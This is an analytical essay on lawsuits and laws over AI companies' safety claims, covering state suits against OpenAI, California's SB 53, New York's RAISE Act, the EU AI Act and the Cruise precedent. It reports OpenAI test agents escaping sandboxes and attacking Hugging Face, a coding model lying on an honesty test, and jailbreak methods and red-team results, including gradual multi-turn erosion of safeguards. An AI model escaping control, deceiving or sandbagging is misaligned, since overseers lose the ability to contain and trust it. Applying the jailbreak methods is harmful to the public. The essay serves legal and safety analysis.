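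In paragraph 209, Florida's deception claim alleges five kinds of misleading conduct. Two concern ChatGPT's ability to do complex tasks and its humanlike manner. The other three, which bear directly on safeguards, are allegations that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe to use, falsely claimed that it went through adequate safety testing, and failed to warn of its dangers.

Of these, the allegation about testing is probably the easiest to check against company records. Florida alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and replaced months of safety testing with a one-week evaluation. Altman allegedly overruled staff personally when they wanted more time. The team that assesses catastrophic risks before each release later called the process "squeezed", according to the complaint. Much of this comes from press reports and former employees.

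Florida has to show that OpenAI's testing was inadequate, not just hurried, and that the company told the public something different. The state may rely on OpenAI's published safety framework, which it says required extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI could reply that GPT-4o was not a high-risk system. But if the company promised more testing than it carried out, that promise was misleading regardless of what ChatGPT later told anyone.

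Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Under state law, a violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so a careless company could meet the standard without having lied. Knowing that ChatGPT sometimes fails is not enough by itself, because the standard concerns the company's own conduct.

The total would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. If it counted ten advertisements as ten violations, the maximum would be $100,000. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, and if the court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion.

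Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Running a company does not by itself make someone responsible for its deceptive advertising, so the state alleges that he took part. It says he chose which ChatGPT features went into production, approved the deceptive conduct and benefited from it. The deception claim names him along with the companies, but a separate fraud claim names only OpenAI.

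Many of the allegations about Altman concern his earlier career. One is that employees at his first company twice tried to remove him over deceptive behavior. These allegations might make a jury trust him less, but they don't show what he knew about ChatGPT's safeguards when OpenAI was advertising them. The alleged decision to overrule safety staff is much more relevant.

Florida is seeking damages, penalties and court orders against OpenAI. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, lists the requested orders, including one that would stop the company from continuing to misrepresent ChatGPT as safe.

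According to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI responded that it had built protections for minors into its products, including a more protective version, a tool that predicts users' ages, and parental controls. It said it gives the protective version to anyone whose age it isn't confident about. Florida alleges that the free version has no age verification. Both claims could be true, since predicting someone's age is different from verifying it.

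### Eight more states, then Texas

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They argue OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so people would trust it, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. The states say ChatGPT abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks.

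Much of this repeats Florida's case, but some states add their own claims. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Arizona alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. If that's right, a parent who relies on OpenAI's parental controls may not find out when something is wrong. Iowa objects to the lack of proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors.

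Arkansas asks for the most far-reaching changes. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the state's 73-page complaint, which alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing of serious risks. The state wants $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each that hurt an older or disabled person. The complaint also cites incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped from their test environments.

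Arkansas wants a court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. The state also wants to ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. These demands go well beyond correcting an advertisement, so a court could find that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT and still decide that consumer law gives it no reason to supervise the company's research.

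Getting around ChatGPT's age limit takes none of the skill or persistence that most jailbreaks require. OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission. Florida alleges that a younger child can open an account by entering a false date of birth. Parents who read that ChatGPT is "safe by default" could reasonably assume that a ten-year-old can't get in that way. Arkansas alleges, under a children's privacy law, that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks.

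OpenAI answered the eight states by saying it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections into our product that many other AI products lack", and added that "no system can be perfect". Anyone can check which protections each product has, so the comparison is more than puffery. The company also told reporters that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average is not very reassuring, because the states are mainly concerned about the few who spend hours on it.

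Altman told Politico in a recent interview that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, replied that attorneys general "refuse to accept that" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Altman's remark is franker than most of OpenAI's advertising and would be hard to call an overclaim, but lawyers can contrast it with the assurance "safe by default" and ask why parents were given only that assurance.

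Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23. Its petition, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), repeats some of Florida's allegations word for word. Klibanoff (2026) points out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose companies compete with OpenAI, was backing the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate. Seven of the eight states that sued together also have Republican attorneys general. This political context does not make the allegations false, and California's Democratic attorney general soon filed his own case.

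### California and OpenAI's own agents

Rob Bonta, who was already investigating Grok, sued OpenAI on November 16. His complaint is about OpenAI's statements on its internal testing, and the harm it alleges does not depend on customer misuse.

OpenAI tests experimental models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep them from reaching outside systems. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that its sandboxes were secure and that it monitored its models closely. In July 2026, hundreds of its agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later.

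California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of agents escaping and using other people's computing resources. If so, its statements about monitoring were misleading even before the attack. An escape alone would be weaker evidence that they were misleading, because a company can describe a sandbox accurately, monitor it closely and still be surprised by a flaw. Failing to notice hundreds of agents for days is harder to reconcile with close monitoring.

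OpenAI left some of the safeguards that protect ChatGPT's users out of this test, so the incident was not a failure of those safeguards. In August a group of attorneys general wrote to the company about its admission that the agent had run without the classifiers it uses to stop released models from pursuing dangerous hacking. In the letter, published as the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of not confirming that the test environment was isolated. Switching off classifiers can be legitimate, since a company can't measure what a model can do while another system keeps blocking it. But the company then relies entirely on the sandbox to contain the model, and readers who know about ChatGPT's classifiers may wrongly assume that they also protect the public during testing.

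Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from his office. OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. California says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, company blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is only the state's account, and companies sometimes have lawful reasons to resist a subpoena. When the eight states sued in October, OpenAI said it would continue to share details of cases in which its AI misbehaved.

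The complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. California also bans large AI developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk. That same month, four nonprofits sued OpenAI and four competitors under the unfair competition law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

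OpenAI may argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of how its maker builds sandboxes. That is plausible for someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails, but a hospital that connects OpenAI's agents to its records would have more reason to care whether the company can control them. Hugging Face and other outside organizations were at risk whether or not they had read OpenAI's assurances, so the nuisance claim fits their situation better than a claim about misleading customers.

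### The defenses open to OpenAI

Some of the assurances in Florida's complaint are vague enough to count as puffery. "Built with safety in mind" describes an intention, and a product built that way can still be dangerous. Calling safety "core to our mission" is also puffery, unless the state can show that OpenAI's leaders didn't mean it. "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is more specific. OpenAI can stress the word "helps", but "by default" implies that the protections work without any effort from parents. A court can compare that claim with what happens when a teenager opens an account.

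OpenAI can also argue that it told people about ChatGPT's limits. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it warned that, given unsafe input, the model might produce harmful content "such as giving advice on committing crimes". Florida quotes this warning as evidence that OpenAI has known for years that its product advises people on committing crimes. That overstates the warning, which said the model might give such advice, not that it routinely did. The warning still shows that OpenAI knew of the risk. It is a weak defense against the claims about advertising, because few parents who see a LinkedIn post will have read a technical report.

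In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This later admission is more useful to both sides. It was candid and gave parents information they could act on, since a chatbot that responds well to a worrying message may respond badly after hundreds more. OpenAI can cite it as evidence that it didn't hide the problem.

The states can cite the acknowledgment as proof that OpenAI knew about the weakness. Florida's lawyers found the "safe by default" post still online on June 1, 2026, about nine months after the acknowledgment. To defend the post, OpenAI would need to show that it had largely fixed the weakness for teenagers by then, or that parents reading the post would have understood the limit. The acknowledgment is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew earlier. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide features prominently in Florida's complaint,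 died in April 2025, as did the two people killed in a shooting at Florida State University. Florida would need other evidence, such as internal messages, to prove that OpenAI already knew about the weakness by then.

If admissions like this one mainly help plaintiffs, company lawyers will advise against making them, and the public will learn less. Courts can limit that effect by looking at what the company did after it learned of a weakness. OpenAI would be at fault for continuing to advertise without mentioning the weakness, and would have a better defense if it had put the warning where parents would see it.

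OpenAI's argument about causation is strongest when someone used ChatGPT to prepare a crime. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three private lawsuits over the Florida State shooting, arguing that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information criminally and that ChatGPT isn't legally a product. If courts agree, Florida's claims that ChatGPT is a defective product will be hard to sustain.

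This argument is weaker against the deception claim. The gunman, who according to Florida asked ChatGPT how to operate a Glock, was not misled about the chatbot's safety, but parents and other customers might have been. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead them to their detriment, not that an advertisement caused the shooting. The fraud claim requires more proof, because in it Florida alleges that consumers actually relied on OpenAI's assurances when they decided to use ChatGPT.

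A free-speech defense also depends on which statements are at issue. A widow suing over the shooting has told a federal court that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. It is hard to say whether the amendment protects a chatbot's answers, especially when they are facts that anyone could find in a library. OpenAI's advertising is a simpler case because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. The company has a stronger defense for statements about its mission, which read partly as opinion and may not be advertising.

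Finally, OpenAI can point to its improvements. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger guardrails, in August 2026. A judge deciding whether to issue an injunction should consider these, because there is less reason to order changes a company has already made. The improvements don't affect whether OpenAI's earlier statements were true, but courts often refuse to treat a later fix as proof of earlier fault, so that companies aren't discouraged from fixing problems.

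Florida doubts how much the first of these changes achieved. It says the parental controls work only if a family links the child's account to a parent's, and that even then OpenAI alerts parents only in "limited situations". The weak point in OpenAI's claim is again "by default", because parents who have not linked the accounts get no alerts.

### From ordinary use to deliberate jailbreaks

Few, if any, of the incidents Florida describes involved a jailbreak. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, asked ChatGPT whether he could take the supplement kratom with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him it was safe, and he died. Nelson wanted a correct answer and had no reason to get around the safeguards. Raine talked to ChatGPT about suicide over many conversations, and Florida alleges that the chatbot helped him plan his death.

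The Florida State gunman intended harm, so his was a case of misuse. But Florida quotes plain questions that thousands of people might ask for innocent reasons, including how a gun works and when the student union is busiest. To detect the danger, the safeguards would have had to connect those questions with others he asked, such as how many people a shooter must kill to get national attention. Florida also cites a journalist who tested ChatGPT with a plain request. Using a free account, the journalist asked about rifles while referring to school shootings and got a recommendation.

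Failures like these are strong evidence against a claim that ChatGPT is safe, because a reasonable parent would expect it to handle plain questions from a teenager in distress or a person who talks about killing people. A deliberate jailbreak is weaker evidence. If a 17-year-old copies a long prompt from a forum to switch off ChatGPT's refusals and gets instructions for making a drug, OpenAI can say that "safe by default" describes the product as it comes, and that the teenager changed it. The states would do better to use a jailbreak against a promise that the safeguards resist deliberate attempts to bypass them, such as "teens can't get around our protections".

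Florida's allegation about testing would apply almost unchanged to claims about misuse safeguards. If a company says it tested a model thoroughly and it didn't, the statement is false no matter how the safeguard later fails. California's theory applies similarly to claims about monitoring users. If a company says it watches for abuse around the clock but checks only a small sample of conversations, an attorney general could challenge that statement without showing that any particular jailbreak worked.

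A claim based on failure to warn would be harder. OpenAI has disclosed successful jailbreaks in its system cards, which makes it easy for a state to prove that the company knew about them but hard to prove that it concealed them. The state would have to argue that ordinary customers never saw the disclosures and would have acted differently if they had. That argument is fairly good for parents, whose children may try a jailbreak out of curiosity, but weaker for an adult who uses ChatGPT for recipes and would lose nothing if a stranger jailbroke it.

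One of Florida's claims addresses misuse more directly. It alleges that OpenAI must warn people about the dangers of ChatGPT, even those that arise from unintended uses. Jailbreaks are foreseeable, but this is a product liability claim, so it could fail if ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI would also argue that the real cause of the harm was the person who broke the safeguard and committed the crime.

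Consumer deception law is mainly meant to protect people who act on what a seller tells them, but someone injured in an attack planned with a jailbroken model may never have used ChatGPT or seen an advertisement for it. Public nuisance law covers harm to the community more generally. Florida and California both allege public nuisance, but courts disagreed about applying it to opioid makers and may disagree again about AI.

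OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations. This can affect a lonely teenager who isn't trying to defeat them. An attacker can use the same weakness to jailbreak the model by starting with harmless questions and slowly moving toward dangerous ones. A company that knows its safeguards can fail in ordinary use has less excuse for implying that they will stop deliberate misuse.

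### Where the cases stand

In the latest known ruling in the state cases, a federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had said in its complaint that it was bringing only state claims, though one of them relies on the federal standards for children's privacy. The ruling was about which court should hear the case, so it leaves the questions above open, and OpenAI can still raise its defenses in state court.

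Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI and Altman from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. By early December, no court was known to have ruled on that request or on whether any of the assurances at issue in the state suits was deceptive.

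## Laws against misleading AI regulators

Consumer protection laws mainly protect customers, but *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from making certain false statements to anyone. It took effect in January 2026.

### What SB 53 forbids

SB 53 contains two bans on "materially false or misleading" statements. The first applies to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It covers statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's most powerful models and about how the developer manages that risk. The second applies only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It covers statements about whether a developer has put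 its frontier AI framework into practice and followed it.

Both bans cover statements to any audience, so a developer can break the law in a launch post, an interview or a private letter to an official.

SB 53 gives a developer a defense if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest mistake, such as reporting a score that a hidden fault inflated, probably meets both conditions if the company tested carefully. If marketing staff at Corvane, the invented AI company, claim without asking an engineer that a classifier screens every answer about pathogens, they may have acted in good faith, but a court could well find the statement unreasonable. The law therefore covers some careless overclaims as well as lies. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the good-faith exception among several amendments that softened the bill, including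 one that lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

SB 53 now sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general can sue for them. The law has no rule for counting violations when a company repeats one false sentence in a launch post, a system card and an advertisement. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under it. California's unfair competition law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so the attorney general might try to use it against smaller developers.

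Large developers can't avoid the bans by publishing nothing, because they must publish a framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can do this in a system card. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* still worries that developers will say less.

The attorney general still needs evidence that a published statement is wrong, and some of SB 53's other rules could provide it. A developer may redact its documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Employees who work on the most serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency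 Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public has no right to see these summaries, so only officials can compare them with the developer's public statements.

### Which claims about jailbreaks it covers

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

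Suppose Corvane makes each of the following claims, and each is false.

| Corvane's claim | Does SB 53 cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "No tester has found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons" | Yes | It describes how Corvane manages the risk of expert-level help with a weapon |
| "Nobody can get our agents to run a cyberattack on their own" | Yes, if such an attack could do enough damage | The agents would act without human oversight |
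| "Our model never writes exploit code" | Doubtful | A person who takes the code and directs the attack is overseeing it |
| "Teens can't get around our protections" | No | The harm is serious but not catastrophic as SB 53 defines it |
| "Our model won't undress people in photographs" | No | The same |
| "We ran every safeguard test that our framework requires" | Yes, if Corvane is a large developer | It is a claim about following the framework |

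SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful" human oversight, which matters because much of the argument over Claude Fable 5 was about exploit code. If a jailbroken model writes the code and a criminal gang uses it to do $5 billion in damage, the gang arguably supplied the human oversight. Corvane could then claim that its false statement had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The attorney general could answer that a gang member who types one instruction and walks away isn't overseeing the attack, or that a general claim about hacking safeguards covers autonomous attacks too.

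The definition also excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form, unless the source is another AI model. If a jailbreak gets Corvane's model to repeat a chemistry textbook, that does little to disprove the company's claims about chemical weapons. It is harder to classify a jailbreak that gets the model to gather facts from forty obscure papers and arrange them into a working plan, because the plan may not be public even though each fact is.

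Companies also use terms that resemble those in the law but have different meanings. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. So OpenAI's statement that a model's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm does not cover an attack that kills 60 people, which SB 53 would count as catastrophic. OpenAI adds that its safeguards address many lesser harms. But an official who assumes that "severe" and "catastrophic" mean the same thing will think OpenAI has promised more than it has.

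### GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks, a watchdog group called The Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The group alleged that this rating required special safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that these safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. They are different from misuse safeguards, which OpenAI had put in place. The dispute is about whether a state can hold developers to their own frameworks, and a broken promise about jailbreak testing would raise the same question.

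OpenAI answered in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its framework was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that a High cybersecurity rating was enough to require safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability in OpenAI's tests and that OpenAI's experts agreed. The company said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

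Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking of such promises, names two other commentators who reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for autonomous work.

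OpenAI's system card supports that last objection. In it, OpenAI concedes that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of computer tasks. OpenAI was more cautious about hacking. It rated the model High without definitive evidence because it couldn't rule out that the model was that capable. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the same way, it might have had to add the disputed safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

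SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and bars them from making false or misleading statements about their compliance, so the attorney general could bring a separate claim for each. The good-faith exception covers only statements. If a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's honest belief that it didn't would be no defense to the claim that it failed to follow the framework. The exception could protect OpenAI's statements that it had complied, provided its reading of the framework was reasonable. The state might answer that a company shouldn't benefit from ambiguity in a document it wrote itself.

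OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by clarifying the framework before the launch. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

OpenAI wrote more carefully about misuse in the same document, and a prosecutor would have trouble calling its account misleading. It reported that red-teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking the system that screens cybersecurity requests and found six complete universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. The UK's AI Security Institute built its own jailbreak in about 10 hours. With up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak worked on 78% of requests. OpenAI also warned that there might be universal jailbreaks nobody had found.

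OpenAI's conclusion that the red-teaming results "demonstrate a high level of effort necessary to bypass this component" is easier to dispute. The red-teamers spent about 230 hours on each complete universal jailbreak, but OpenAI noted that the more skilled groups were faster, and the institute was faster still. An official who read only the conclusion would overestimate the protection against experts, although OpenAI printed the numbers nearby.

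No official is known to have acted on the Midas Project's allegation by early December 2026. In February the California Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) later announced that the office had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena in September. But that investigation concerned the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face, and Attorney General Rob Bonta's November lawsuit over such incidents relies on California's general laws. The escape doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, but it was the kind of danger that the disputed safeguards were meant to reduce, which makes the dispute over wording seem less of a technicality.

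### Rules that companies write for themselves

A developer can also avoid such disputes by promising less. Gallagher says that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher considers the new document much thinner because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, and in February 2026 the company dropped the central one, a promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

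A developer that moves a promise from the framework required by SB 53 to a voluntary policy no longer has a legal duty to keep it, but must still describe it truthfully. SB 53 bans false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would violate it by falsely claiming to have followed a safeguard rule in its voluntary policy.

Gallagher's larger complaint is that no independent party checks whether a company has followed its framework before it releases a model. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 may be stronger for not prescribing safeguards, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to choose the best ones. Ball's argument is persuasive against prescribing safeguards but weaker against checking companies' statements, because an official can find out whether a company ran the tests it described without knowing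 the best way to block a jailbreak.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will add a second state regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), every frontier developer that offers its models in New York may not make false or misleading statements and must produce a report for each new model, much like the one California requires.

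Lawmakers moved the RAISE Act closer to SB 53 before it was final. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that they adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and each later one $3 million. New York goes further than California in giving a new office in its financial regulator the power to write detailed rules, which could specify exactly what developers must report about their safeguards.

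The EU's AI Act relies much more on direct questions. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can require a developer to hand over documents and information. Under Article 91, the request must specify what information the Commission wants. The developer remains fully responsible for an incomplete, incorrect or misleading answer, even if its lawyers supplied it.

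Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model developer that intentionally or negligently gives such an answer. The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that misleads national authorities about other AI systems generally risks up to 1% or €7.5 million. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year. 3% of that would be about $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

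The EU rule is especially useful against half-truths because it includes the word "incomplete". Suppose the AI Office asks Corvane to list every successful jailbreak from its last round of testing, and Corvane replies that its testers found no universal jailbreak, leaving out nine narrow ones. Although Corvane could argue about how readers understood that sentence if it appeared in a launch post, as an answer to the AI Office it is incomplete because it omits most of what the office asked for.

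Developers can show that they comply with the act by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must describe the model's safeguards, explain why they are sufficient and state their limitations. Under the code, safeguards should also withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks. A report that left out a known way around a safeguard would therefore be hard to defend as a full account of the safeguard's limitations. Because the report isn't an answer to a formal request, the fine for misleading answers may not apply to it. The AI Office could close that gap by formally requesting the same information.

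Most of the act's duties for these developers began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or impose fines until August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What Cruise left out

No one is yet known to have been penalized under these laws for a false statement about AI safeguards. The closest American precedent is a case about self-driving cars, which prosecutors brought without needing a special AI law.

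On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what the company then told regulators.

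Cruise employees met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration by video the following morning. They described the crash without mentioning the dragging and tried to play a recording, but technical problems kept the regulators from seeing that part. In the afternoon Cruise filed a written report that again left out the dragging, even though the form asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day but didn't correct the report, and its follow-up ten days after the crash also omitted the dragging.

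Cruise admitted in November 2024 that it had provided a false record to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine and agreed to run a safety compliance program and report on it every year. If it broke the agreement within three years, prosecutors could pursue the original charge. The highway agency had already fined it $1.5 million for the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash*.

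The fines were small compared with Cruise's other losses. Fortune (2024) reported that California suspended Cruise's license to run driverless cars, its leaders left and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. The crash would have caused some of this damage even if Cruise had been candid, so it isn't possible to say how much the omission added.

Cruise gave regulators the video that contradicted its report, but prosecutors still treated the report as false. An AI developer that sends officials a reassuring two-page summary along with a 300-page system card should therefore not expect the system card to excuse a serious omission from the summary. Cruise's later silence also hurt it, because it had ten days to notice the mistake and could have corrected it in a second report.

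The comparison with Cruise has limits. Cruise admitted that it meant to influence the investigation, so an AI company that carelessly left something out would not be guilty of the same crime. The highway agency had also specifically asked what happened after the crash, which made the omission easy to prove. SB 53 requires only "summaries" of a developer's risk assessments and their results. A developer that omits a narrow jailbreak from a summary can argue that every summary leaves something out. A form that asked for each successful jailbreak, the version tested and the hours spent would make that argument much harder to make.

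### When a voluntary promise becomes a false statement

Companies also make promises that no statute requires. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers of control over frontier models. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models for dangers including cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive all their reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

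The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation, with only a vague reference to future laws. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters it was just "a start".

Breaking such a promise doesn't make it a lie, because the promise described a plan. If Corvane meant to hire an auditor when it signed the accord but then failed to find one, its statement was honest. If its managers never intended to hire anyone, they lied when they signed, but outsiders could rarely prove that without internal messages.

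A company takes a greater legal risk when it describes a promised audit as already done. Suppose Corvane writes on its website that "independent auditors verify our bioweapons safeguards", but its auditor has only read the company's policies and has tested nothing. This is a claim about the present, so the FTC or a state can check it against the auditor's records. SB 53 also applies if Corvane is a frontier developer, because the claim concerns how it manages catastrophic risk. If Corvane is large enough and has also promised audits in its frontier AI framework, it breaks the law by not carrying them out, even if it never mentions auditors again.

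Outsiders may soon be better able to check companies' claims that they follow the accord. The White House said on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). After that date, a company that claims to follow the accord should be able to name its auditor and explain what the auditor examined.

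At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US AI companies promised to maintain safety frameworks and keep to them. Gallagher recounts that xAI published its full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework included a rule against releasing a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. If the framework contained no such exception, it misdescribed xAI's practice almost as soon as it was published. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, but a large developer that did the same today could face a penalty for breaking its framework.

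### Whether federal law has displaced the state rules

SB 53 doesn't apply where Congress or the courts decide that federal law overrides it. Neither had done so by early December 2026, although the federal government had been trying for a year. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

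The White House (2026) then asked Congress for a law that would override state AI rules. According to Gallagher, its recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress had followed the recommendations exactly, it could have removed the state bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk without replacing them.

Members of Congress have drafted their own versions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House proposal in June from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws but give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December.

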